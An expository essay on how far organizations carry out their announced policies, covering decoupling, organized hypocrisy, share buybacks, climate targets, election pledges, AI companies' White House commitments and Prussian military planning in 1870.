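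They object to the phrase "unintended consequences" because it implies that results should match the original plan and that problems arise in implementation. This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts every departure from a plan as a failure. The farm loans were not in the bank's plan, but the board might have asked for them if it had known the district.

Despite this objection, it is still necessary to compare actions with plans. A software company that built a product for small shops after reading the bank's January announcement has lost money in the farming district, even if the bank's change was sensible. If the bank's managers revise the strategy all year, the company needs to know which parts the branches may change and how soon anyone will publish the revision. Head office never hears about many departures from the plan, so the company may have to ask the branches.

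## Policies adopted but not practised: decoupling and organized hypocrisy

Middle managers often change a strategy without telling head office. But leaders also adopt policies that they don't expect anyone to follow closely, because outsiders want to see them. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization formally adopts a policy or structure but carries on its daily practice without it. For example, a factory might appoint a safety officer and write a forty-page manual because its insurer asks for one, while the foremen run the machines as they always have.

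### Structures that outsiders expect

The classic account of decoupling is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Researchers kept finding that people in organizations broke rules and left decisions unimplemented. Most theories assumed that organizations have departments, rules and programmes because these help to coordinate work. If these formal structures control work so poorly, that assumption could not fully explain why organizations have so many of them.

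Meyer and Rowan argued that societies develop shared beliefs about what a proper organization looks like, which laws, professions and public opinion reinforce. An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings it money, staff and protection from criticism. For example, a company may employ economists whose forecasts nobody reads, because investors trust a plan that includes forecasts. If the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

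The structures that outsiders expect interfere with an organization's work. General rules don't fit every case, so a government-required curriculum may not suit the children in a given classroom. Outsiders also differ in what they expect, and an organization that tries to please them all ends up with contradictory rules.

Meyer and Rowan considered four ways an organization can respond when the structures expected of it don't fit its work, and found a drawback in each. It can refuse to adopt the structures, but it then loses the support they bring. It can follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but they will soon notice that little works. It can admit that its rules don't fit the work, but this undermines its legitimacy. It can also promise reform, but it then concedes that its present arrangements are wrong.

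Decoupling avoids these problems. The organization keeps the structure, while managers leave the details of the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and collect little information about results. For example, a hospital counts the patients it treats, not those it cures. Managers avoid close inspection because it would only create a public record of the gap between structure and practice. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept the organization's own description of itself.

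An organization's practices can depart from its policies without anyone lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and many work hard behind the scenes to keep the organization running. A teacher who ignores the official curriculum, for example, may be teaching well.

The argument also implies that decoupling is more likely where work is hard to check. Customers can inspect a car, so a car maker whose quality policy existed only on paper would lose sales. It is much harder to tell whether a school has educated someone. An outsider who wants to rely on a policy should therefore find out whether anyone can check the work it covers, and whether they would want to. Meyer and Rowan presented their argument as propositions for others to test, and did not estimate how common decoupling is.

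### Brunsson's organized hypocrisy

In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, the Swedish organization scholar Nils Brunsson (1986) argued that when outsiders want incompatible things, organizations win support by reflecting these conflicts in what they say, decide and produce. He called the result hypocrisy, meaning it more as a description than an accusation.

Suppose the residents of a town want cars out of the centre, while its shopkeepers want more parking. The mayor pleases the residents with a speech about a car-free centre. The council votes to close the main street in eight years, which gives both sides something. Meanwhile it extends the car park, which pleases the shopkeepers. The speech has made the closure less likely, because without the speech and the vote, the residents might have protested until the council closed a street this year.

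An organization's actions can also prompt it to talk in the opposite direction. A council that is already closing streets, for example, has good reason to talk about how much it values motorists. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* uses the term "reverse coupling" for a related pattern, in which organizational actions counteract, and so compensate for, ambitious talk by managers.

Brunsson also thought that elaborate decision-making could replace action. If the council commissions a study of twelve traffic schemes, it will look serious about the problem, and the study will produce objections to all twelve. His book *The Organization of Hypocrisy* contrasts two ideal types, which real organizations mix. The "action organization" needs agreement so that its members can act together, while the "political organization" gains support by representing disagreement.

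This theory makes a different prediction from Meyer and Rowan's. If a policy is merely decoupled from practice, reading it barely helps an outsider predict what the organization will do. But if talk replaces action, a strong statement is evidence that the action will not follow, so an outsider who knew this could predict quite well by expecting the opposite of what the organization announced.

### When talk and action should move apart

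The council can use talk in place of action only if the two groups want different things and the residents are willing to accept a speech, at least for a while. They are more likely to accept it if the promised action is far off or hard to check, as with some climate targets. Closing the street must also have a drawback for the council, which could otherwise simply close it.

An organization's actions should match its statements when its audience can check whether it follows through and punish it if it doesn't, or when leaders need the statement in order to act. For example, a company that plans a new factory has to tell suppliers and recruits, and if they don't believe it, the factory will open late or not at all.

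Even if organizations that talk more do less, the talk may not be the cause. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms are willing to reform and 50 are reluctant. Whatever they say, 80% of the willing firms and 20% of the reluctant ones will reform. Investors put more pressure on the reluctant firms, so 40 of those publish a reform policy, compared with 10 of the willing ones.

| | Firms | Reform | Share that reform |
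|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Publish no policy | 50 | 34 | 68% |

The firms with a policy reform less than half as often as the others, although publishing the policy did not affect whether they reformed. An investor choosing between the firms would still do better to pick one without a policy. But a campaigner would be wrong to conclude that persuading firms to publish policies makes them less likely to reform. To show that, a researcher would need to know what the same firms would have done if they had not published a policy.

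### Incentive plans that paid nothing

James Westphal and Edward Zajac made the first large statistical studies of decoupling. Their *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) examined plans that were supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to the company's long-term performance. Shareholders wanted such plans because they gave executives a reason to raise the company's value. Executives had less reason to like them because they made pay riskier.

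A company adopted a plan when its board approved it and set aside shares for it. The plan affected nobody's pay until the board granted some of those shares, so the researchers could compare adoption with use by reading the documents companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. Companies granted no shares under 54% of the plans.

Westphal and Zajac found that adopting plans without using them was most common in companies with powerful chief executives and in those that had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later ones seemed to want the legitimacy that a plan had come to bring. So a company that adopts a policy before it is fashionable probably has its own reason for doing so, while one that adopts it after everybody else may only be avoiding questions.

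In a follow-up study, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) used ten years of data on more than 400 corporations. They found that share prices rose when companies adopted incentive plans, even if the companies never used them. Companies that adopted plans without using them were also less likely to make other reforms that would have weakened the chief executive's control over the board.

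This is close to what Brunsson describes, because shareholders received an announcement and chief executives kept their power. But the reforms that became less likely were different from the one the company had announced, so the result doesn't show that adopting an incentive plan made a company less likely to pay its chief executive that way.

### Two pictures of share repurchases

A company that buys back its own shares returns cash to the shareholders who sell. It usually announces a programme for a certain number of shares and then buys them on the stock market over months or years. The announcement allows the company to buy the shares but does not oblige it to. Executives may prefer to keep the cash for acquisitions or other projects of their own.

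Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 share buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990. For each of the five years after adoption, they divided the number of shares a company bought by the number it could have bought under the programme that year, and found an average of 9%.

As Westphal and Zajac expected, companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. They measured that power by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, the proportion of directors appointed since the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned. Companies also bought back less if they shared directors with companies that had left buyback programmes unused, or if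 they had earlier adopted incentive plans without using them. Westphal and Zajac concluded that executives learn from their own and other people's experience that they can adopt a policy without carrying it out.

The estimated effect of the chief executive's power is small. In the main model, a one-standard-deviation increase in power lowers purchases by about 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with the average of 9%. The effect of shared directors is larger, but only in an extreme comparison. The model implies that a company would buy about 2 percentage points less a year if all the firms with which it shared directors had bought none of their announced shares instead of all of them. Both effects were larger in combination. They are useful as evidence that politics affects buybacks, but less useful for predicting what one company will do.

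Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, found much better follow-through. In 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990, companies bought within three years an average of 74% to 82% of the shares they had announced.

Part of the contrast arises because the figures cover different periods. A company that buys 9% in each of five years completes about 45% of its programme, or 38% if the 9% is of the shares still left to buy each year. Westphal and Zajac's figures for the companies' earlier programmes imply a similar completion rate of about 43%. But a difference remains, because at 9% a year a company would have bought only about a quarter of the planned shares after three years.

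The samples also differ. After the stock market crash of October 1987, many companies announced buybacks, some probably mainly to calm investors. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, notes that Stephens and Weisbach left out the last quarter of 1987. He reports 995 announcements in that quarter and 944 in the rest of the decade. Westphal and Zajac's period includes the crash, and they don't mention excluding that quarter. If companies carried out few of the programmes they announced in those weeks, leaving them out would raise the average considerably.

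The data were also incomplete, because American companies did not have to report purchases of their own shares at the time. Researchers estimated these purchases or relied on what companies chose to disclose. Westphal and Zajac used a commercial database, which they checked against the financial press, so their figure would be too low if companies left any purchases unreported. Errors in estimating purchases could have moved Stephens and Weisbach's average in either direction.

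An average completion rate also hides the companies that bought almost nothing. Simkovic reports that 43% of the companies in Stephens and Weisbach's study bought fewer shares than they had announced, and that 10% bought less than 5% of what they had announced. For example, if 57 of 100 companies complete their programmes, 33 buy 60% of the shares and 10 buy 2%, the average is 77%. A later study of 2,297 companies, which Simkovic also cites, found that 27% had bought nothing after four years.

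The average completion rate before 2004 was therefore probably well above 9% and may have been well above half, but the data are too poor to settle on one figure. It is also unclear how many of the unfinished programmes were never meant to be carried out. Stephens and Weisbach found that companies bought more when their share price had fallen and when they had more cash, so a company may have announced a programme sincerely and stopped buying because its shares were no longer cheap.

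Buybacks don't fit the strong version of organized hypocrisy. Companies that announced a programme were far more likely to buy shares than those that had not, so an announcement was a useful but unreliable guide to what a company would do. One result does give Brunsson some support. Pension funds and other large institutions were pressing companies to buy back shares, yet in two of Westphal and Zajac's four models, companies with more institutional ownership carried out less of their programmes. In the other two models, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

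### What happens when outsiders can check

Investors could have discouraged empty announcements by ignoring them. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes research in which Westphal and Zajac found that investors' reactions to buyback announcements changed from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as beliefs about good corporate practice changed. They found no sign that investors became more sceptical as evidence of unused programmes accumulated. Investors who doubt an announcement may still buy the shares if they expect everyone else to believe it.

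From 2004, American companies had to report each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought back each month, the average price, and how many they could still buy. Simkovic tracked 365 buyback programmes announced that year. After 20 months, the programmes were on average 80.3% complete, compared with 62.6% in earlier research.

This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument, since decoupling depends on people not checking. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figures came from estimates and voluntary reports, while Simkovic had data on actual purchases. Companies may also have had other reasons to buy more shares in 2004 and 2005. But if the rule caused even half of the increase, it made announcements more reliable just by requiring companies to report what they had done.

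### Policies carried out to no effect

Inspection can make an organization follow its policy without making the policy effective. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization doesn't carry out its policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which it carries out the policy but the policy does little for its stated purpose. Foremen who ignore the factory's safety manual are an example of the first. The second occurs if they follow the whole manual, but it is about ladders and most of the injuries come from one old press.

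Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders demand more evidence of compliance. An inspector can easily check that a factory has trained its staff and filled in the forms, so the factory does both, but it is harder to establish whether the training prevents accidents. Similarly, a company that must report its share purchases may finish its buyback programme to avoid criticism, even if the shares have become too expensive to be worth buying.

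An outsider needs to know whether the gap is between policy and practice or between practice and results. Once inspectors enforce the factory's safety policy, a firm that sells safety training can rely on it, because the factory will buy the courses. The policy then has a realization rate of 100%, but the workers at the press still cannot rely on it to prevent injuries.

### Empty policies that become real

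A policy that an organization adopts but doesn't follow can still change how it works later. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted a new budgeting system while its officials kept allocating money the old way. To make the system look genuine, the agency hired people with the training to understand it. Many of them believed in the system, and as their numbers and influence grew, the agency began using it to allocate money.

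The people the leaders hired to help keep policy and practice apart ended up bringing them together. A study that ended after the first few years would have found a clear case of decoupling. The agency is only one case, though, and its new staff might have left or given up if older officials had kept control of promotions.

Some researchers on corporate social responsibility similarly argue that "aspirational talk", in which a company describes itself as better than it is, can lead to improvement even if the company never fully lives up to it. Employees may take such talk seriously, and campaigners can quote it back to the chief executive. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019), in *Timely hypocrisy?*, take time into account when considering whether a company is being hypocritical. A statement that is false of a company today may honestly describe what its managers are trying to do.

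The same speech could therefore make action less likely by satisfying the people who demanded it, or more likely by giving them something to hold the speaker to. In the town with the car park, the council can extend the car park without opposition if residents stop pressing it after the mayor's speech. A traffic engineer hired to plan the closure, however, would have a reason to keep asking from inside the town hall when it will happen. An outsider could check the town's payroll and budget for such a post, which would be better evidence than the speech, though the case of Polaroid's digital researchers shows that staff and money do not guarantee action.

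## Announcements checked against later action: investment, climate targets and election pledges

Researchers have compared dated investment plans, climate targets, election pledges and AI companies' safety commitments with later records. These comparisons come closer than any survey to measuring how often large organizations do what they say.

### Investment plans

For several decades, the American government asked firms early each year how much they planned to spend on buildings and equipment in the coming months. Each firm gave a sum of money, which could be compared directly with its later spending. Lamont (2000), in *Investment Plans and Stock Returns*, used data from 1948 to 1993 and found that these plans explained more than three quarters of the variation in the yearly growth of total business investment, adjusted for inflation.

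Suppose investment growth typically differs from its long-run average by 8 percentage points. A forecaster who predicts average growth every year will typically be wrong by 8 points. One who uses the plans will typically be wrong by about 4, because the plans leave a quarter of the variation unexplained and the typical error is proportional to the square root of that share (√0.25 = 0.5).

This is a large improvement on a forecast that adds the usual growth to last year's spending. The plans would add less to a forecast that also used last year's growth, profits and interest rates, but the three-quarters figure does not show how much less.

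The share of variation in growth that plans explain is not a realization rate either. If every firm spent exactly 5% less than it had planned every year, the plans would explain all of the variation, even though no firm had ever kept to one. National totals also hide errors that cancel out. If one firm drops a planned $10 million warehouse and another adds an unplanned one for the same amount, the total matches the plans although neither firm followed its own.

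*Capital Budgeting Uncertainty and Misallocation*, which uses a nationally representative sample of firms in Japan, finds that a firm's investment plan strongly influences how much it then invests. It also treats the freedom to adjust spending when conditions change as another way, besides planning, for firms to deal with uncertainty, so a firm that departs from its plan has not necessarily planned badly.

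Profits seem to account for some of the departures. In Lamont's data, firms as a whole tended to spend more than planned in years of high profits. In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) used a quarterly survey of American chief financial officers and found that the officers' expectations of earnings growth explained both planned and actual investment. Standard measures, such as a company's stock-market valuation, did not contain the same information.

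A plan may therefore predict spending largely because both follow from the same forecast of earnings. Gennaioli and colleagues also found that the officers' forecasts were predictably wrong, apparently because the officers expected recent trends in earnings to continue. An outsider might sensibly trust an investment plan a little less after a run of good years, when optimism is most likely to have inflated it, but this inference combines two separate findings and would need its own test.

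### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that it would cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17% from the 2013 level by 2020. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention the target. The company had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) uses Finnair to introduce a study in *Nature Climate Change* of 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. The researchers, from three American business schools, relied on the companies' own reports to CDP, a non-profit platform for environmental disclosure. They counted a target as disappeared if the company stopped reporting progress on it or postponed it. The number of companies that reported success is the total minus the other two groups.

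| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 31% |

Among the companies that reported a result, 88% had met their target. Of the 320 that did not report one, the researchers examined 117 whose targets were for absolute emissions, meaning total tonnes rather than tonnes per unit of output, and 63% of these would have missed. If the same was true of all 320, then about 72% of the 1,041 companies met their targets or would have done so. The 117 may not be typical, but they show that not reporting a result is a bad sign, though not proof of failure, since more than a third of them would have met their targets.

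These targets set a number and a year but, like a profit target, left the means open. A company's emissions may fall because it sells a factory or because its electricity supplier closes a coal plant. The final year was 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy, so some companies probably met an absolute target by accident. The 61% is therefore closer to a success rate than to a realization rate.

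The companies also chose their own targets. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute told Columbia News Service that such commitments are often modest, and an easy target raises the success rate without making a company more reliable. Outside scrutiny was also limited. The researchers searched two databases of business news for the 88 companies that had admitted failure and found coverage of three.

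Climate targets have since become normal for large American companies. Jones (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed one in 2025, compared with 34% in the much broader Russell 3000, and considers many of the targets at risk. If late adopters take their targets less seriously, as late adopters of executive incentive plans did, the recent targets will prove less reliable than those for 2020, but most of them are not due for years.

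### What parties promise before elections

In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They found that parties that went on to govern carried out a clear majority of their pledges, at least in part. Yet in 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that the politicians they elect try to keep their promises.

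The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific, testable action or outcome. A promise of fair treatment for all did not qualify, however firmly the party worded it. Country specialists then looked for evidence in laws, ministerial decrees and budgets, and judged whether the government had carried out the pledge fully, partly or not at all.

An earlier manuscript, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), covers slightly fewer pledges and describes how well the researchers agreed. Nine of them independently marked the pledges in part of a Canadian manifesto, and the average agreement between any two was 74%. Seven of them judged whether governments had carried out 40 pledges, and agreed 93% of the time. Deciding what a party had promised was apparently harder than deciding whether it had kept the promise. However, all seven used evidence gathered by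 the country's specialist, so the 93% does not show that another researcher would have found the same evidence.

The manuscript *Promises made, promises kept?* (Schneider and Thomson, 2026) reports that governing parties carried out 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges at least partly, or 59%. This is a generous standard. In the paper's example, a party promises to cut a tax rate from 25% to 20% but cuts it only to 23%. Researchers would count the pledge as partly fulfilled, though taxpayers got only two fifths of the promised cut. The 59% also includes 755 promises to leave something as it was, of which parties kept 89%. Without them, the rate is 56%.

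In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition were at least partly fulfilled, because the governing parties had made similar pledges or took up popular ideas, or because any government would have carried them out. A governing party's fulfilment rate therefore overstates how much its manifesto helps a voter predict what will happen. Researchers seldom have such a useful baseline for companies, because there is no record of what a rival board would have done.

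### One party or several

British parties that governed alone with a majority at least partly carried out 86% of their pledges. In Sweden, single-party minority governments did so for 87% of theirs, and a majority coalition for 68%. The Swedish comparison holds the country constant, but it covers only 264 pledges.

Parties that go on to govern together sometimes make conflicting election promises, which no government could keep in full. Before the Dutch election of 1994, the Labour Party promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, and the Liberal Party promised to freeze them. The two then formed a coalition with a third party. Labour partly carried out its pledge, so the Liberals could not carry out theirs, even if they had meant it.

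Thomson and colleagues compared types of government, allowing for economic growth, time in office and other differences. The odds that a party would carry out a pledge were about two thirds lower in a majority coalition than in a single-party majority government. For example, if a party governing alone had an 80% chance of carrying out a pledge, a similar party in a coalition would have about a 58% chance. Parties that governed alone without a majority did no worse than those with one. Canada's Liberals lasted just over a year as a minority government from 2004 and still carried out 72% of their pledges at least partly.

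Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely to fulfill its pledges than its partners were, and a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if another governing party had made a similar one. Controlling the relevant ministry made no clear difference. The difference between single-party and coalition governments was less certain when the researchers compared governments only within the same country and accounted for which party held the prime minister's post. Part of the advantage of governing alone may be that the party always has its own prime minister.

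Events outside a government's control also affect whether parties keep their promises, though it is hard to show how. Schneider and Thomson found that parties kept fewer promises in countries that were more exposed to the world economy. In their model, the chance of fulfilment is 81% where exposure is low and 50% where it is high. They expected economic uncertainty to explain part of the difference but found no statistical evidence that it did.

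Before the 2022 election, Australia's Labor Party promised to keep tax cuts that the previous government had already passed. In January 2024, after a long rise in prices and interest rates, it roughly halved the promised cuts for higher earners and moved the savings to people on lower incomes. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, blamed the lasting effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Both were under way when his party made the promise, but he argued that nobody had foreseen how long their effects would continue. This explanation may be true, and it is also what a politician would want voters to believe, much like a company's explanation of a bad year in a letter to shareholders.

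### AI companies' commitments to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies that develop or use AI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their models, to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly what the models could and couldn't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

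The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored every company on all 30, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

A company scored zero on an indicator when the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company itself, but this does not prove that it did nothing. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model, was only 17% or 23%. (Wang and colleagues give both figures, which differ because of one company's score, Palantir's.) A company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe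 it, and several signatories hardly develop models at all. If the companies had done half of the things for which the researchers found no evidence, the overall average would be about 77%.

The score can also be too high. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those without models that generate either got full credit. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some exploitation.

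The version of the commitments that the first seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company that never built such a model could have complied without doing anything.

The 53% therefore measures how much relevant conduct the companies had made public, and their realization rate could be well above or below it. It is close to the 59% for election pledges and the 61% for climate targets, but the three figures use different criteria, so they don't show that organizations do roughly 60% of what they say. A party got credit for part of a tax cut, a company for emissions that may have fallen by accident, and an AI developer for publishing evidence of a single step.

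### What seems to make a statement reliable

The four kinds of statement differ in several ways that could affect whether organizations act on them.

| | Investment plans | Climate targets | Election pledges | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget already committed | Often | Often unclear | Rarely before the election | Unclear |
| Control over the outcome | High | Partial | Higher for a party governing alone | High for most |
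| Time horizon | Up to a year | Several years | Usually one term | No clear deadline |
| Outside checking | Government survey of spending | Mostly companies' own reports | Opponents, journalists and researchers | Researchers using companies' own disclosures |

Investment plans have an advantage in almost every row, so their accuracy can't show which advantage matters. Comparing statements of the same kind is more informative.

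Control over the outcome is the best-supported explanation for why some announcements are carried out more often than others. Parties that govern alone fulfil more of their pledges than parties in coalitions, even though both write similar manifestos and face voters afterwards. This evidence is correlational, because researchers cannot choose which countries have coalitions. Outsiders can still apply the idea easily by asking who else would have to agree before the organization could act. For example, a company that promises to build its own warehouse needs fewer people's consent than one that promises to cut its suppliers' emissions.

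The evidence that committing money makes organizations more likely to carry out their plans is weaker. Investment plans probably predict spending so well partly because a firm that orders machines in January is likely to pay for them by December. To show this, researchers would have to compare plans with and without signed contracts. The pledge study suggests that having money available helps governments keep their promises. Each additional percentage point of economic growth raised the odds of fulfilment by about 12%, although the effect did not appear in every group of governments.

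Organizations need time to act on their plans. Governments that lasted longer carried out more pledges, and the odds of a pledge being carried out rose by at least a third for each extra year. But a distant deadline also gives leaders more time to change their minds or leave. The disappearing climate targets fit that explanation but are not a test of it, because they all ended in the same year and the published shares are not broken down by when the companies set them.

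Outside checking probably helps as well. The best evidence is that American companies completed more of their announced share buybacks after a rule made them report their purchases. The climate study is consistent with this, since companies could drop a target without anyone noticing, but it has no comparison group of closely watched companies. New reporting rules in the European Union and California could provide one. If targets there disappear less often, researchers will still need to check whether companies are cutting emissions or have started to promise less.

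### When organizations announce only what they already mean to do

A company can wait to announce a factory until it has bought the land and signed the contracts. Its announcements will then have a very high realization rate, because it has not announced its doubtful plans. It can also stop reporting on a target it is about to miss. Both practices make announced plans look more reliable than an organization's plans as a whole.

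When a company announces something it has already decided to do, the announcement is a good forecast for an equipment supplier. But a government that asks companies for a commitment wants to change what they do, and a high score for keeping the commitment is not evidence that it succeeded. The AI companies that signed commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. Their automated search for evidence also went back to the start of 2023, so some of the conduct that earned points may predate the commitments.

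The investment survey is less open to this problem because the government put the same question to every firm surveyed, including those that expected to spend less and would never have issued a press release about it. Parties have more freedom over what they promise, but they do not make only safe pledges. Thomson and colleagues point out that the Republican Party regularly promises a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, which would need majorities in Congress that it has no realistic chance of winning. A party may include such a pledge to satisfy its supporters or to have something to give up in negotiations.

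Parties differ in the share of their promises they keep. If they promised only what they expected to deliver, those heading for a coalition or a weak economy would promise less, and the shares would be similar. Schneider and Thomson likewise found that parties make no fewer promises when their country is more exposed to the world economy, even though they keep fewer of them.

Companies can stay silent more easily than parties, so selection is probably a larger problem in the climate and AI studies.

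## Military plans, friction and commander's intent

Parties that govern alone keep more of their promises than parties in coalitions, probably because fewer people can stop them. Armies should have an even greater advantage in carrying out plans, because officers can punish anyone who refuses an order and soldiers train for years to follow instructions. Even so, orders didn't keep American advisers in Vietnam out of combat. An army also has an enemy trying to make its plans fail, so when a plan breaks down, it helps to know whether the enemy or the army itself caused the failure.

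### Friction

In *On War*, Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon, used the word "friction" for whatever makes real war different from war on paper. His first example is a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of his journey in an evening, on a good road. At the next station he finds no horses, or very bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and is glad to arrive at all. These obstacles are all ordinary, but he could not have listed them before he set out.

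Although a commander directs a battalion as a single unit, any of its hundreds of men can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make such delays more common, and chance adds others. Fog may keep a report from reaching the general, or rain may turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Discipline helps with only some of these problems. Clausewitz thought that a commander with an iron will could overcome friction but would wear out his army. He believed friction would lessen only as an army became used to war, which a general cannot bring about by giving orders.

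Clausewitz wanted generals to know about friction and not to expect a precision that it makes impossible, but he did not conclude that they should stop planning.

### What Moltke said about first contact

Helmuth von Moltke led the Prussian General Staff in the wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. In *On Strategy* (1871), he wrote that commanders can be sure of a plan of operations only until their army first meets the enemy's main force. People usually quote him as saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy, but his claim was narrower. Parts of a plan may still hold after that first meeting, though nobody can count on them.

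His reason was that the result of each battle changes the situation on which the next decision depends. If each battle can end in three ways, a planner who wants to be ready for every possible situation after three battles has to prepare for 27.

The Prussian mobilization of 1870 shows how closely an army can follow a plan before it meets the enemy. According to Moltke's history, *The Franco-German War*, his staff had written timetables for every body of troops, with the hour of departure, the length of the journey and the stations where the men would eat. King William ordered mobilization on the night of 16 July, and two weeks later 300,000 men had assembled on and beyond the Rhine. Moltke claimed that the original instructions needed no changes. He was judging his own work, but so many men could hardly have arrived so quickly if the timetables had not mostly worked.

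The French plan failed before the Germans had interfered with it. The French meant to mass their army in Alsace and cross the Rhine quickly, but the railways could take only 100,000 men to Strasbourg, and another 150,000 had to get off at Metz. Reservists filled the depots because officers there often did not know where the men's regiments were. Staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France. These details also come from Moltke, who had no reason to present the French favorably. If they are roughly right, hierarchy cannot explain the difference between the two armies, because both were hierarchical. The Prussians, however, had worked out beforehand what their railways could carry.

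### The battle nobody had planned for 6 August

By early August, three German armies were close to the French border. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Moltke intended to cross the river Saar on a wide front on 9 August, pin down the French army and send troops round its flanks. He had given the roads at Saarbrücken to the Second Army. But Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, who commanded the First Army, wanted to attack the enemy first and sent his men onto those roads. The museum catalogue museum-digital adds that Steinmetz ignored an order not to attack until the Second Army had arrived.

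Around noon on 6 August, the First Army's 14th Division reached Saarbrücken. Its commander, General von Kameke, saw French troops on the heights at Spicheren and took them for a rearguard covering a retreat. He attacked at once, with only one brigade at hand. The French troops belonged to a corps of about 28,000 men in a very strong position.

Other German commanders marched towards the sound of the guns, some before receiving orders to do so. Three generals took charge one after another as more senior officers arrived. The French withdrew that night. They had lost 4,078 men and the Germans 4,871. Moltke later wrote that the French outnumbered the Germans throughout the battle, but Weapons and Warfare puts at least 35,000 Germans on the field by late afternoon, so his account probably makes the victory look better than it was.

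At one o'clock, the German 13th Division was little more than four miles from the fighting. Its officers believed the battle was over and camped at the place their corps commander had assigned before the battle began. Moltke thought a determined attack by the division would have ended the battle. The division missed that chance while carrying out its orders, although the approach of its advance guard in the evening helped persuade the French to leave.

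The French commanders had also meant to help one another. Marshal Bazaine ordered support for the corps at Spicheren, but one division was barely halfway there by dark and another arrived too late. A third turned back because the wooded hills muffled the guns and its commander thought the firing had stopped.

Moltke accepted the battle and made use of it. In his history he argued that a victory in the field almost always fits into a strategic plan. This one had stopped a French corps from withdrawing unharmed and had put his armies in contact with the enemy's main force. Critics answered, with some justification, that it had spoiled more important plans. Moltke had wanted to hold the French in place while he surrounded them, and a defeat three days early gave them a reason to retreat. Kameke was also lucky. A prompt French counterattack could have destroyed his division, and historians might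 have cited him as a warning against initiative.

Moltke also excused commanders who lost. Bungay's *Strategy as Intent* describes how he defended two Austrian generals whose unauthorized advance had helped him beat them at Königgrätz in 1866, on the grounds that people have to take risks in the confusion of war. But Larousse's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz* records that Moltke later removed Steinmetz for insubordination at Metz. Unlike Kameke, who had misjudged a new situation, Steinmetz had disregarded instructions he knew about.

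Spicheren was one of three battles in nine days that subordinates started or continued when headquarters had not planned them for those days. On the same day as Spicheren, further south at Wörth, the Crown Prince of Prussia wanted to rest his troops and ordered his commanders not to bring on a battle. General von Kirchbach was already so heavily engaged that he continued on his own responsibility. The Bavarians on his flank obeyed the order and withdrew just when he needed them. They later returned, and the Germans won but lost more than 10,000 men. On 14 August, near Metz, a brigade commander saw the French retreating and attacked, and the nearest units joined in.

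Moltke normally gave the army commanders general directions and left the details to them. He tightened his control for the advance to the river Moselle, when the French might have struck one army before the others could help. He moved headquarters to the front line and had it send specific orders to each corps.

### Orders that give a purpose

In a guide of 1869, which Bungay quotes at length, Moltke told commanders not to order more than was strictly necessary or plan beyond the circumstances they could foresee. The higher the commander, the shorter and more general the order should be, with each level adding only what the level below cannot work out for itself. Subordinates must understand the purpose well enough to keep pursuing it when circumstances require them to depart from their orders.

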